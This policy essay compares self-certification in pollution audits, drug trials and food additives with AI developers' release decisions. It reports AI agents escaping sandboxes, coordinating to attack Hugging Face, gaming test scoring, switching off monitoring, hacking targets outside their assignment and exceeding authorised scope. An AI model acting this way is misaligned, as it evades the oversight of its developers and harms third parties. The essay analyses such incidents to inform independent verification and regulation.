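In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. They had tried one themselves with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. It concerned factories, mostly textile plants, rather than finance, but it directly tested what the American reforms had left unchanged.

Factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Yet the factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

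The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with these features:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

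Near the end of the second year, the same colleges repeated readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. In the repeat readings, 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of the factories, where a false reading would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. If they never failed a clean reading, the share of readings actually over the limit that they passed fell from about 65% to about 14%. These rates happen to be close to those of the invented lax and strict certifiers of coding agents, which passed 70% and 20% of unsafe agents. The share of passes that were correct rose from about 66% to about 92%.

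Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year also reported more truthfully for the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old one, mainly because the dirtiest factories cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The difference in averages depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to 0.11. Better audits could reduce pollution because the regulator acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories.

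The experiment introduced all the changes at once, so the results can't be credited to the change of paymaster alone. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat readings, since a factory could still have bribed the auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after one of their readings was checked, so random repeat checks probably contributed a good deal.

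The experiment is also better evidence about auditors who invent results than about those who interpret real ones too generously, which seems the more likely problem at an AI developer. Repeat measurements would expose both problems, but only if the two sides agreed on what to measure. Unlike the limit for smoke readings, the meaning of "serious fault" is not yet agreed.

### Checking AI developers' forecasts

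Economists could show that the German banks were biased by comparing the number each bank had recorded with whether the borrower later defaulted. Nobody can score an AI developer's claim that its agent is "ready". To make the claim testable, the developer would have to forecast, say, one serious fault per 1,000 unreviewed changes, and record the forecast before knowing the result. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act, arguing that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

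Suppose the coding-agent company makes that forecast, but the true rate is five faults per 1,000 changes, and someone re-checks 1,000 changes chosen at random. Finding four or more faults would be strong evidence against the forecast, because the chance of that would be only 2% if the forecast were accurate, compared with about 73% at the true rate. If the forecast were only a quarter too low, like those of the German banks for the same borrower, detecting the bias reliably would take more than 50,000 checks, so researchers would have to combine results from many customers or several developers.

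They could also copy the German comparison more closely. A developer and an outside evaluator could both forecast the fault rates of two agents, one whose launch depends on the result and an older one that the developer no longer sells. If the developer's forecast was lower than the evaluator's only for the agent awaiting launch, the most likely reason would be the developer's stake in the launch.

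Someone also has to look for the outcomes. A bank notices when a borrower stops paying, but a leak of records can go unnoticed, just as Gujarat's regulator didn't know about the smoke until engineers measured it. AI developers mostly choose and pay their own evaluators, so the Gujarat results are a reason to have someone else choose which changes to re-check and pay for the work.

Even a large sample can miss failures that come all at once. Years of low losses on mortgages made CDOs look safe until house prices fell across the United States and thousands of borrowers defaulted together. Copies of one AI model share weaknesses, so an unusual input could make many of them fail in the same week. A good record on 50,000 ordinary changes would be almost no evidence about that risk.

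## Drug trials and food ingredients

In the United States, a drug company runs and pays for the trials of its own drug but cannot sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the results and approved the drug. A company that wants to put a new substance in food can often decide for itself that the substance is safe, without telling the FDA. The FDA oversees both industries, so comparing them helps show what a regulator adds when the maker does the testing.

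### Trials with different sponsors

In 2017, Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of how sponsorship affects medical research. They combined 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independently funded studies found that a product worked, for example, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

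The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and they did better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. An inspector relying on those checks would therefore have missed whatever produced the difference in results, and might also miss it in an AI developer's tests. But the review couldn't rule out the innocent explanation that companies pay for trials of better drugs.

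Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, largely avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs that had different funders. Her main sample was 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved in a trial, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on a placebo. When it wasn't involved, the figures were 25% and 23%. The maker's involvement therefore went with an extra advantage of

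$$(47 - 31) - (25 - 23) = 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

Across all the drugs, the maker's involvement raised a drug's reported advantage over the other treatments in the trial by 49%. This effect was somewhat smaller but still clear after Oostrom accounted for how long each drug had been on the market. The effect was larger for drugs that later sold more, which fits the idea that a bigger financial stake produces more bias, although favorable results may also have increased sales.

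### The missing trials

Companies could get favorable results by designing trials to suit their drugs, or by publishing only the trials that went well. The trial features Oostrom could observe, such as doses and patients' ages, explained only about 4% of the effect. This estimate is very imprecise, and she couldn't observe some features, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

Selective publication seems to explain much more. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the effect by 20%. But her sample contained results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010. If each unpublished trial she found represented four like it, the effect would fall by about half. If the full set of trials were four times the size of her sample, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished ones she found, it would fall by about 90%. She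 treats these figures as rough because nobody knows what the missing trials found.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured selective publication more directly by comparing the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in medical journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as favourable | Published as unfavourable | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
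| Favourable | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfavourable or unclear | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the published papers, 94% of trials favoured the drug. The FDA's reviewers, who also had the unpublished trials, judged that 51% of all the trials did. The published papers overstated the drugs' effect by about a third. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how often companies had withheld papers and how often journals had rejected them.

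Oostrom estimates that properly discounting sponsored results would mean about 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs. That estimate is probably too high if selective publication is the main reason sponsored results look better, because the FDA sees many of the trials that doctors don't. An AI developer's customers are mostly in the doctors' position, since they see only the tests the developer publishes.

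### Registering a test in advance

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required investigators to register a trial before they enrol patients and to state which outcomes they will measure. Outsiders can then see when a result is missing and whether the investigators changed their definition of success. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after 2005. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though that evidence is weaker. Attitudes to openness were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain all of the decline.

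Registration achieves little if nobody enforces it. A US law requires companies to report the results of many trials within a year of finishing them, but Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied, and as of 2020 the government had never fined anyone. In 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. Only nine reported their outcomes correctly. The rest omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

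Even so, Oostrom doesn't want to stop companies from sponsoring trials, because much research depends on their money. She would rather require them to publish every result, Drug Discovery News reported.

The coding-agent company could register its tests too. Before starting, it would publish the version of the agent, the number of changes it would check, the test period, and its definition of a serious fault. This would prevent it from deciding after the test that two of the four faults weren't serious.

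However, AI tests are much easier to rehearse than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so few companies would run a secret one first. The coding-agent company could try 20 versions of its agent overnight, pick the one that did best, and then register a test on the same tasks. To prevent this, an outsider could choose new tasks after the company had registered a version and promised not to change it.

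Outcomes fixed in advance also miss unexpected events. No test plan is likely to have listed "breaks into Hugging Face", for example. Drug trials deal with this by recording the illnesses that patients suffer during the trial, whether or not anyone suspects the drug caused them. An AI developer could similarly publish every harmful action its agent took during a test.

### Raw data

Drug companies give the FDA data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. GlaxoSmithKline's trial of paroxetine in adolescents shows why this matters. A 2001 journal article described the drug as effective and well tolerated. A 2015 reanalysis by Joanna Le Noury and colleagues found that it had done no better than a placebo on any of the planned measures of effectiveness and had serious harms, including suicidal behaviour. The FDA had reviewed the trial years earlier and never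 approved paroxetine for adolescents.

Outsiders rarely get this kind of access. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials and found only five whose data were readily available to others.

For a coding agent, the raw data are records of what the agent did on each task and how the company scored it. An examiner with these records could recount the faults, including any the company had excused. Records of real work would contain customers' private code, so some customers might refuse to share them.

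Accurate records can still mislead if the agent behaves differently when someone tests it. Medicine has a mild version of this problem, since patients in trials may take their pills more reliably than other patients do, but the pills work the same way in or out of a trial. Anthropic has warned that an AI model might recognize when it is being tested, and nobody has a reliable way to hide the test from it. An examiner could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the agent's ordinary work. But if the company has already dropped human review, some faults will do damage before the examiner finds them.

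### Food ingredients

In 1958, Congress required companies to get approval for new food additives, but exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). People originally understood the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026). Companies have since used it for many new substances.

FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* explains that a company relying on scientific studies needs evidence as good as it would need for approval, and that the evidence should ordinarily be published. But the company can judge for itself whether it has met this legal standard. If it keeps its reasoning secret, outside experts can hardly have agreed with it, so an unreported decision is hard to reconcile with the requirement that safety be generally recognized.

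Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined 451 decisions that companies had voluntarily reported to the FDA from 1997 to 2012. The manufacturer's own employees made 22% of them, and employees of a consulting firm the manufacturer had chosen made 13%. Expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the other 64%. No manufacturer used a standing panel selected by a third party. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 78% of the panels included at least one of the ten most frequent panellists.

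Neltner and colleagues acknowledge that these conflicts don't prove that any decision was wrong, and that experienced panellists may know the rules better. But someone who hopes for a place on the next panel has a reason to avoid seeming difficult. *Out of balance*, a 2023 follow-up by Matouskova and two of the original researchers, Neltner and Maffini, reported that the conflicts persisted.

When a company does notify the FDA, the agency can object but has little power to stop the company beforehand. The FDA had finished with 1,215 notices by March 2025, according to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, its economic analysis of a proposed new rule. It had no questions about 79% of them and found the evidence insufficient in 2%. In the other 19%, the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. Companies presumably do this most often when a review is going badly, and the FDA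 says some of these products stayed on the market.

Nobody knows how many substances companies have never reported. The FDA assumes between 1,000 and 3,000, and takes the lower figure from a 2011 study by Neltner and colleagues. It also assumes that the unreported substances resemble the reported ones. That seems optimistic, since a company has more reason to report a substance when its evidence is good.

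The FDA may learn that an ingredient is dangerous only after people fall ill. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported illness after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, and more than 130 went to hospital. The FDA concluded in 2024 that tara flour did not meet the standard for "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The source was easier to find because the illnesses were sudden and people had eaten the same unusual dish. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) notes that tracing an illness to an additive is often difficult, particularly when the illness develops slowly. Patients whose records leak from a clinic have similar difficulty tracing the resulting harm to its source.

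In August 2026 the FDA proposed making companies report most of these decisions. The public had until 9 December to comment, and the requirement takes effect only if the agency issues a final rule. Under the proposal, companies could still sell a substance while the FDA reviewed it. Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) adds that failing to report a substance would not make it illegal to sell, but would make later scrutiny more likely. For substances already on the market, companies could file a shorter report without the safety data.

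Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) objects that the proposed rule still wouldn't require a safety evaluation before sale. According to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), the rule reverses the FDA's earlier view that mandatory notices would take too many resources. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) expects a significant legal challenge, which the rule may not survive.

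American AI developers have about as much freedom to loosen oversight as food companies have to add ingredients. A compulsory notice would be a small and probably cheap step for them too. The FDA estimates that its proposal would cost about $10.5 million a year, with 2,000 unreported substances already in use. The coding-agent company might have to tell an agency that it was dropping human review and attach its test results. It could go ahead immediately, but if records later leaked from several clinics, investigators would know which agents had been working unsupervised. The notice would fail, as the food notices do, if the agency lacked the staff to read it or the company could withdraw it without consequences.

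### The power to refuse

In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more. The company withdrew its application in 1962, after doctors abroad linked the drug to thousands of babies born with malformed limbs. Kelsey hadn't known of this danger when she first objected, but she could keep the drug off the market because the company had to convince her it was safe before selling it.

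Patients may go without a useful drug while they wait for its approval, though. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that a programme begun in 1992 to speed up reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they put the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000. The estimate depends on how much good the drugs did, but it suggests that the earlier delays had done great harm.

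In the earlier example, reviewing only one coding task in ten saved $1,800 a day per customer. If the agent was safe, a ten-month wait would cost the company and each such customer about $550,000. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, and the approval would apply to a product nobody wanted.

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, but an AI agent can change every week, and any change could make the old test results irrelevant. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A 2022 law lets it approve a maker's plan for future changes, including how the maker will test them. Changes within the plan then don't need fresh approval. An agency could similarly approve the coding-agent company's method of testing new versions. But the company would then run the tests and decide whether it had passed, so its financial stake could again influence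 the result. A new model might also have abilities that the approved tests didn't cover, and the company should then have to return to the agency.

### Who pays the FDA

Since 1992, drug companies have paid for much of the FDA's work on drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, and industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends to regulate human drugs.

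A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take the drug to a more lenient American regulator. The FDA therefore has less reason to please an applicant than the credit-rating agencies had to please the banks that brought them CDOs to rate.

The industry as a whole still has influence because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with companies over what they will get in return, including review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers who are about to miss a deadline may settle for weaker evidence.

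The FDA can also become too close to a single company. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted to accept the key trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. But the fees that drug companies pay the agency may have had little influence on the approval, since patients' groups had also pressed for it.

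An AI regulator could charge every developer a fee set by law, which would be better than having developers choose and pay their own evaluators. But hundreds of companies pay the FDA, whereas a few large developers would probably supply most of an AI regulator's budget. If one of them threatened to stop releasing models in the United States, the regulator might have to decide in its favour or lose a large part of its income. Congress could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing the budget from taxes and using the fees only to repay the Treasury.

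## What the AI developers' own record shows

Outsiders know about a few dozen decisions by AI developers, far fewer than the thousands of German bank forecasts that economists could check. The developers themselves are the main source for most of these decisions. The most useful to study are the close calls of 2025 and 2026, in which a company had reasons both to go ahead and to hold back.

### Decisions that favoured release

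In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update. It admitted that launching was the wrong decision. GPT-4o was a chatbot rather than an agent, but this is the clearest case on record because OpenAI itself described the warning it had overridden. The fault was also discovered quickly because millions of people could see it.

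The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI released in February 2026, is harder to judge. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. It had found that an earlier agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fell short of the "High" rating, but expected a model to reach it soon. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached that rating, but treated the model as High as a precaution.

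Under the framework, that rating was supposed to trigger special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the agent without them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the agent's safety report, it interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods.

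OpenAI's cautious rating therefore had less effect than it seemed likely to have. OpenAI clarified the unclear rule when a product was ready to launch, and did so in a way that allowed the launch. It was entitled to clarify the rule, and may well have meant it that way all along, but this reading would be more convincing if OpenAI had published it before having a model it applied to.

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts told Fortune they doubted OpenAI had properly applied the same kind of safeguard to models it used internally. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This makes the Midas Project's worry look reasonable, but it doesn't show that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex did harm, since the agents in July ran mainly on a different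 model.

The Midas Project has since made a second complaint. In May, OpenAI published another policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promises to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The group says OpenAI published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI denies breaking the law and says its older framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The group points out that the older framework has no separate rating for loss of control.

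In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company, which was a threshold in its safety policy at the time. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

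The survey's main weakness is that everyone in it worked for the company and presumably had a share in its success, which would have been just as much of a problem with 100 respondents. The small sample matters less. If 15% of the staff had believed the model could do the job, a random 16 would all have said no only about 7% of the time. Anthropic did admit that ruling out the threshold was getting harder, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as crossing the threshold would have required. Its verdict is therefore less self-serving than it looks, because deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold saved the company less work.

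When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it also relied on its own measurements. Besides the comparison with human testers, it had tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which its agents had overstepped their instructions. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions. To its credit, Anthropic published both figures, but it set no public limit on misses beforehand.

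### Changing the framework itself

A developer can change its own standard when it is about to fail it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

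The argument may be right, but any developer can make it at any time by pointing to the others. A pledge that binds only a company with a comfortable lead will rarely bind anyone in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

Revising a framework isn't necessarily a sign of bias, so the direction of the changes matters, and the record is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than before because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. GPT-5.3-Codex also received a cautious rating alongside a lighter requirement.

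### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents ran mainly on an internal research model with reduced safeguards. They were placed in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but some of them found a way out.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They believe the agents guessed that the site might hold solutions to the exercises. METR, which investigated in August, thought the agents seemed to focus more on how the test was scored. METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents reached five customer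 datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests.

The attack did little damage, but OpenAI's failure of oversight was more serious. Hundreds of its agents worked together for days, and OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told the company about the attack. A company that misses this in its own test environment has weak grounds for certifying how its agents behave when they are not monitored.

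### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In effect, California accuses OpenAI of falsely certifying its own testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

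California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

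California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of them.

OpenAI counted the 80 incidents itself. Not all were successful attacks, and many may have been minor. OpenAI may also have been waiting to notify the organisations affected, or still working out what had happened. But Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* noted that the company had promised on 16 September to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", so triviality is a poor excuse for leaving them out. The severity of the missing incidents matters most. If a neutral person found the undisclosed 53 or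 more as serious as the published 27, the gap would look like a backlog, whereas it would look like concealment if OpenAI had left out the worst ones.

California hasn't been able to make that comparison. It subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and says it has received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, outsiders learned the larger number only because an official with legal powers asked questions.

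The state also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that account is accurate, OpenAI had improved its ability to detect escapes faster than its ability to stop them.

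California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards, its new system for identifying misbehaviour, and the technical and independent reports it had published since July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

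He has a point about the other developers. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists further incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to Georgia's vote-count data, and cites press reports that attribute both to Anthropic's models. But a developer that told the public it had the problem under control can't defend itself by pointing out that every developer has the problem. A problem that every developer has also weakens the case for self-certification more than one careless company would.

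Some of the evidence against OpenAI also comes from its own disclosures. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A developer that expects such reports to be used against it in lawsuits may publish fewer of them, so outsiders would know less if a court punished developers more for disclosing problems than for staying silent about them.

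### Decisions that cost money

Developers have also shown restraint. Before any of the summer's incidents became public, Anthropic had delayed the general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Most other examples of restraint came after the incidents became public.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, a month after disclosing its models' three break-ins, Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

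In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its framework and one it had never used before. It started releasing the model on 3 September in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group access to the full functions. On 25 September it announced another pause in training its most capable models. Headwaters Wire reports that, by California's account, this pause ended on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

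These decisions are evidence that developers sometimes act against their immediate interest, but how much they gave up is less clear. OpenAI still released Astra in early September after the August pause, and it has not said what either pause cost. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra looks expensive, but a purely selfish company might well have withheld it too, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, another public break-in could have brought harsher regulation, and the government had shown in June that it could stop a release.

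### Twelve close calls

In each decision below, the developer stood to earn more immediate revenue by releasing a model or loosening its limits. "With" means the developer did so, and "against" means it held back.

| Decision | With or against revenue | Stated grounds | What came out later | After a public incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o update, April 2025 | With | Good test scores; users liked it | Users complained; OpenAI withdrew it within days | No |
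| Anthropic adds safeguards to Opus 4, May 2025 | Against | Could not rule out help with weapons | No agreed verdict on whether the model needed them | No |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without disputed safeguards, February 2026 | With | Framework did not require them | Watchdog alleged a breach; OpenAI disputes it | No |
| Anthropic judges Opus 4.6 below research threshold, February 2026 | With | Staff survey and internal tests | METR noted reliance on unpublished evidence | No |
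| Anthropic drops pledge to pause, February 2026 | With | Pausing alone would not help | Anthropic still paused some training in August | No |
| Anthropic delays Mythos, spring 2026 | Against | Hacking ability | Sceptics thought other pressures contributed to some of its costly choices | No |
| Anthropic makes auto mode the default, August 2026 | With | Catches more than tired users do | Outside testers found it missed 7% of simulated attacks | Yes |
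| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Against | Needed stronger controls | Another agent escaped in September | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August 2026 | Against | Needed better security and alignment work | No published outside check | Yes |
| OpenAI limits Astra's hacking functions, September 2026 | Against | "Critical" rating | UK testers found unrequested simulated attacks | Yes |
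| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Against | Agents bypassed controls | Ended after six days, California alleges | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Against | Model exceeded its authorised scope | No published outside check | Yes |

The developers favored revenue in five decisions and went against it in seven, which on its face is hard to reconcile with the view that money decides everything. The timing is more informative, since they favored revenue in four of the six decisions before the July disclosures but only one of the six afterwards. One natural reading is that developers become careful when the public is watching.

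The numbers are too small to establish that. Randomly shuffling the 12 outcomes among the dates would produce a split at least this lopsided in the same direction about one time in eight. The decisions also aren't independent, since most of the later ones were two companies responding to the same few months of trouble. Developers presumably learned something in July about what their agents could do, so they might have grown more cautious even if nobody else had found out.

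The choice of cases is a bigger problem. A developer has a reason to announce a pause, which makes it look responsible, and little reason to announce that it dropped a slow test or let an agent run longer. Critics search mainly for broken promises. Developers and critics determine most of what outsiders hear about, and neither has any reason to report a dull decision that turned out well. The absence of Google, Meta and xAI from the table reflects how little is public about their difficult decisions more than how well they made them.

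For many of the decisions, nobody knows what the right choice was. OpenAI has said that the GPT-4o launch was a mistake. But whether Anthropic was wrong to drop its pledge depends on what its rivals would have done during a pause, and whether Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards depends on attacks that never happened. Outcomes don't prove whether a decision was careful, because they also depend on luck.

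### What outsiders found when they tested the same systems

A developer's rating of its own model is easier to judge when someone else has rated the same model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were far too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. The praise is more credible than the criticism because Anthropic had nothing to gain from it.

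METR has mostly agreed with developers' conclusions while criticising the reasons for them. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work inside the company. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because METR depended on Anthropic for much of the information.

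The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

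This doesn't contradict OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which was already the highest available. But that rating measures how well a model can hack when told to, whereas the institute measured how often it hacked unprompted. For an agent that works alone, unprompted hacking matters at least as much, and it falls in an area that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI's main framework doesn't rate. OpenAI could have rated every category in its framework accurately and still said little about the danger that surfaced in July.

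Broad scorecards are less useful here. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the rest lower grades. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is much more capable than people. The panel worked largely from published policies and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a developer could raise its grade by writing better documents. The institute also has its own cause to promote, as it is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. The overall grades do not separate OpenAI from Anthropic or show how often either company's agents escaped.

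No developer in these comparisons rated a model as safe when an outsider, looking at the same evidence and asking the same question, had rated it dangerous. That is mildly favourable to the developers, but it would be stronger evidence if outsiders had tested more models and chosen the questions themselves.

### A test that could decide

The missing evidence is a full list of close calls and a second opinion on each. A developer could record every decision to release a model or loosen an agent's limits, including those it now treats as routine product changes. Staff would write down the evidence and the pass mark before each decision. A panel of outside engineers would then make its own decision from the same file, with the launch date, the revenue forecast and the company's decision removed.

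Suppose the panel and the company disagreed on 12 of 60 files, and the company was more lenient in 10 of the 12. If each side were equally likely to be the lenient one, the company would be more lenient in 10 or more of the 12 only about 2% of the time. But if the company tended to be more lenient in three out of four disagreements, that result would still occur only about 39% of the time, so the panel might need several years of files, or files from several developers, to detect that pattern.

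Leniency alone wouldn't prove bias, because the company's engineers may understand the system better than the panel does. Two comparisons would help separate knowledge from self-interest. If the company was more lenient only when a lot of money was at stake, better knowledge would be an unlikely explanation, unless its staff also knew those systems best. Rechecking a random sample of the agents' actions after each time controls were loosened would show whether the company or the panel had predicted the faults more accurately.

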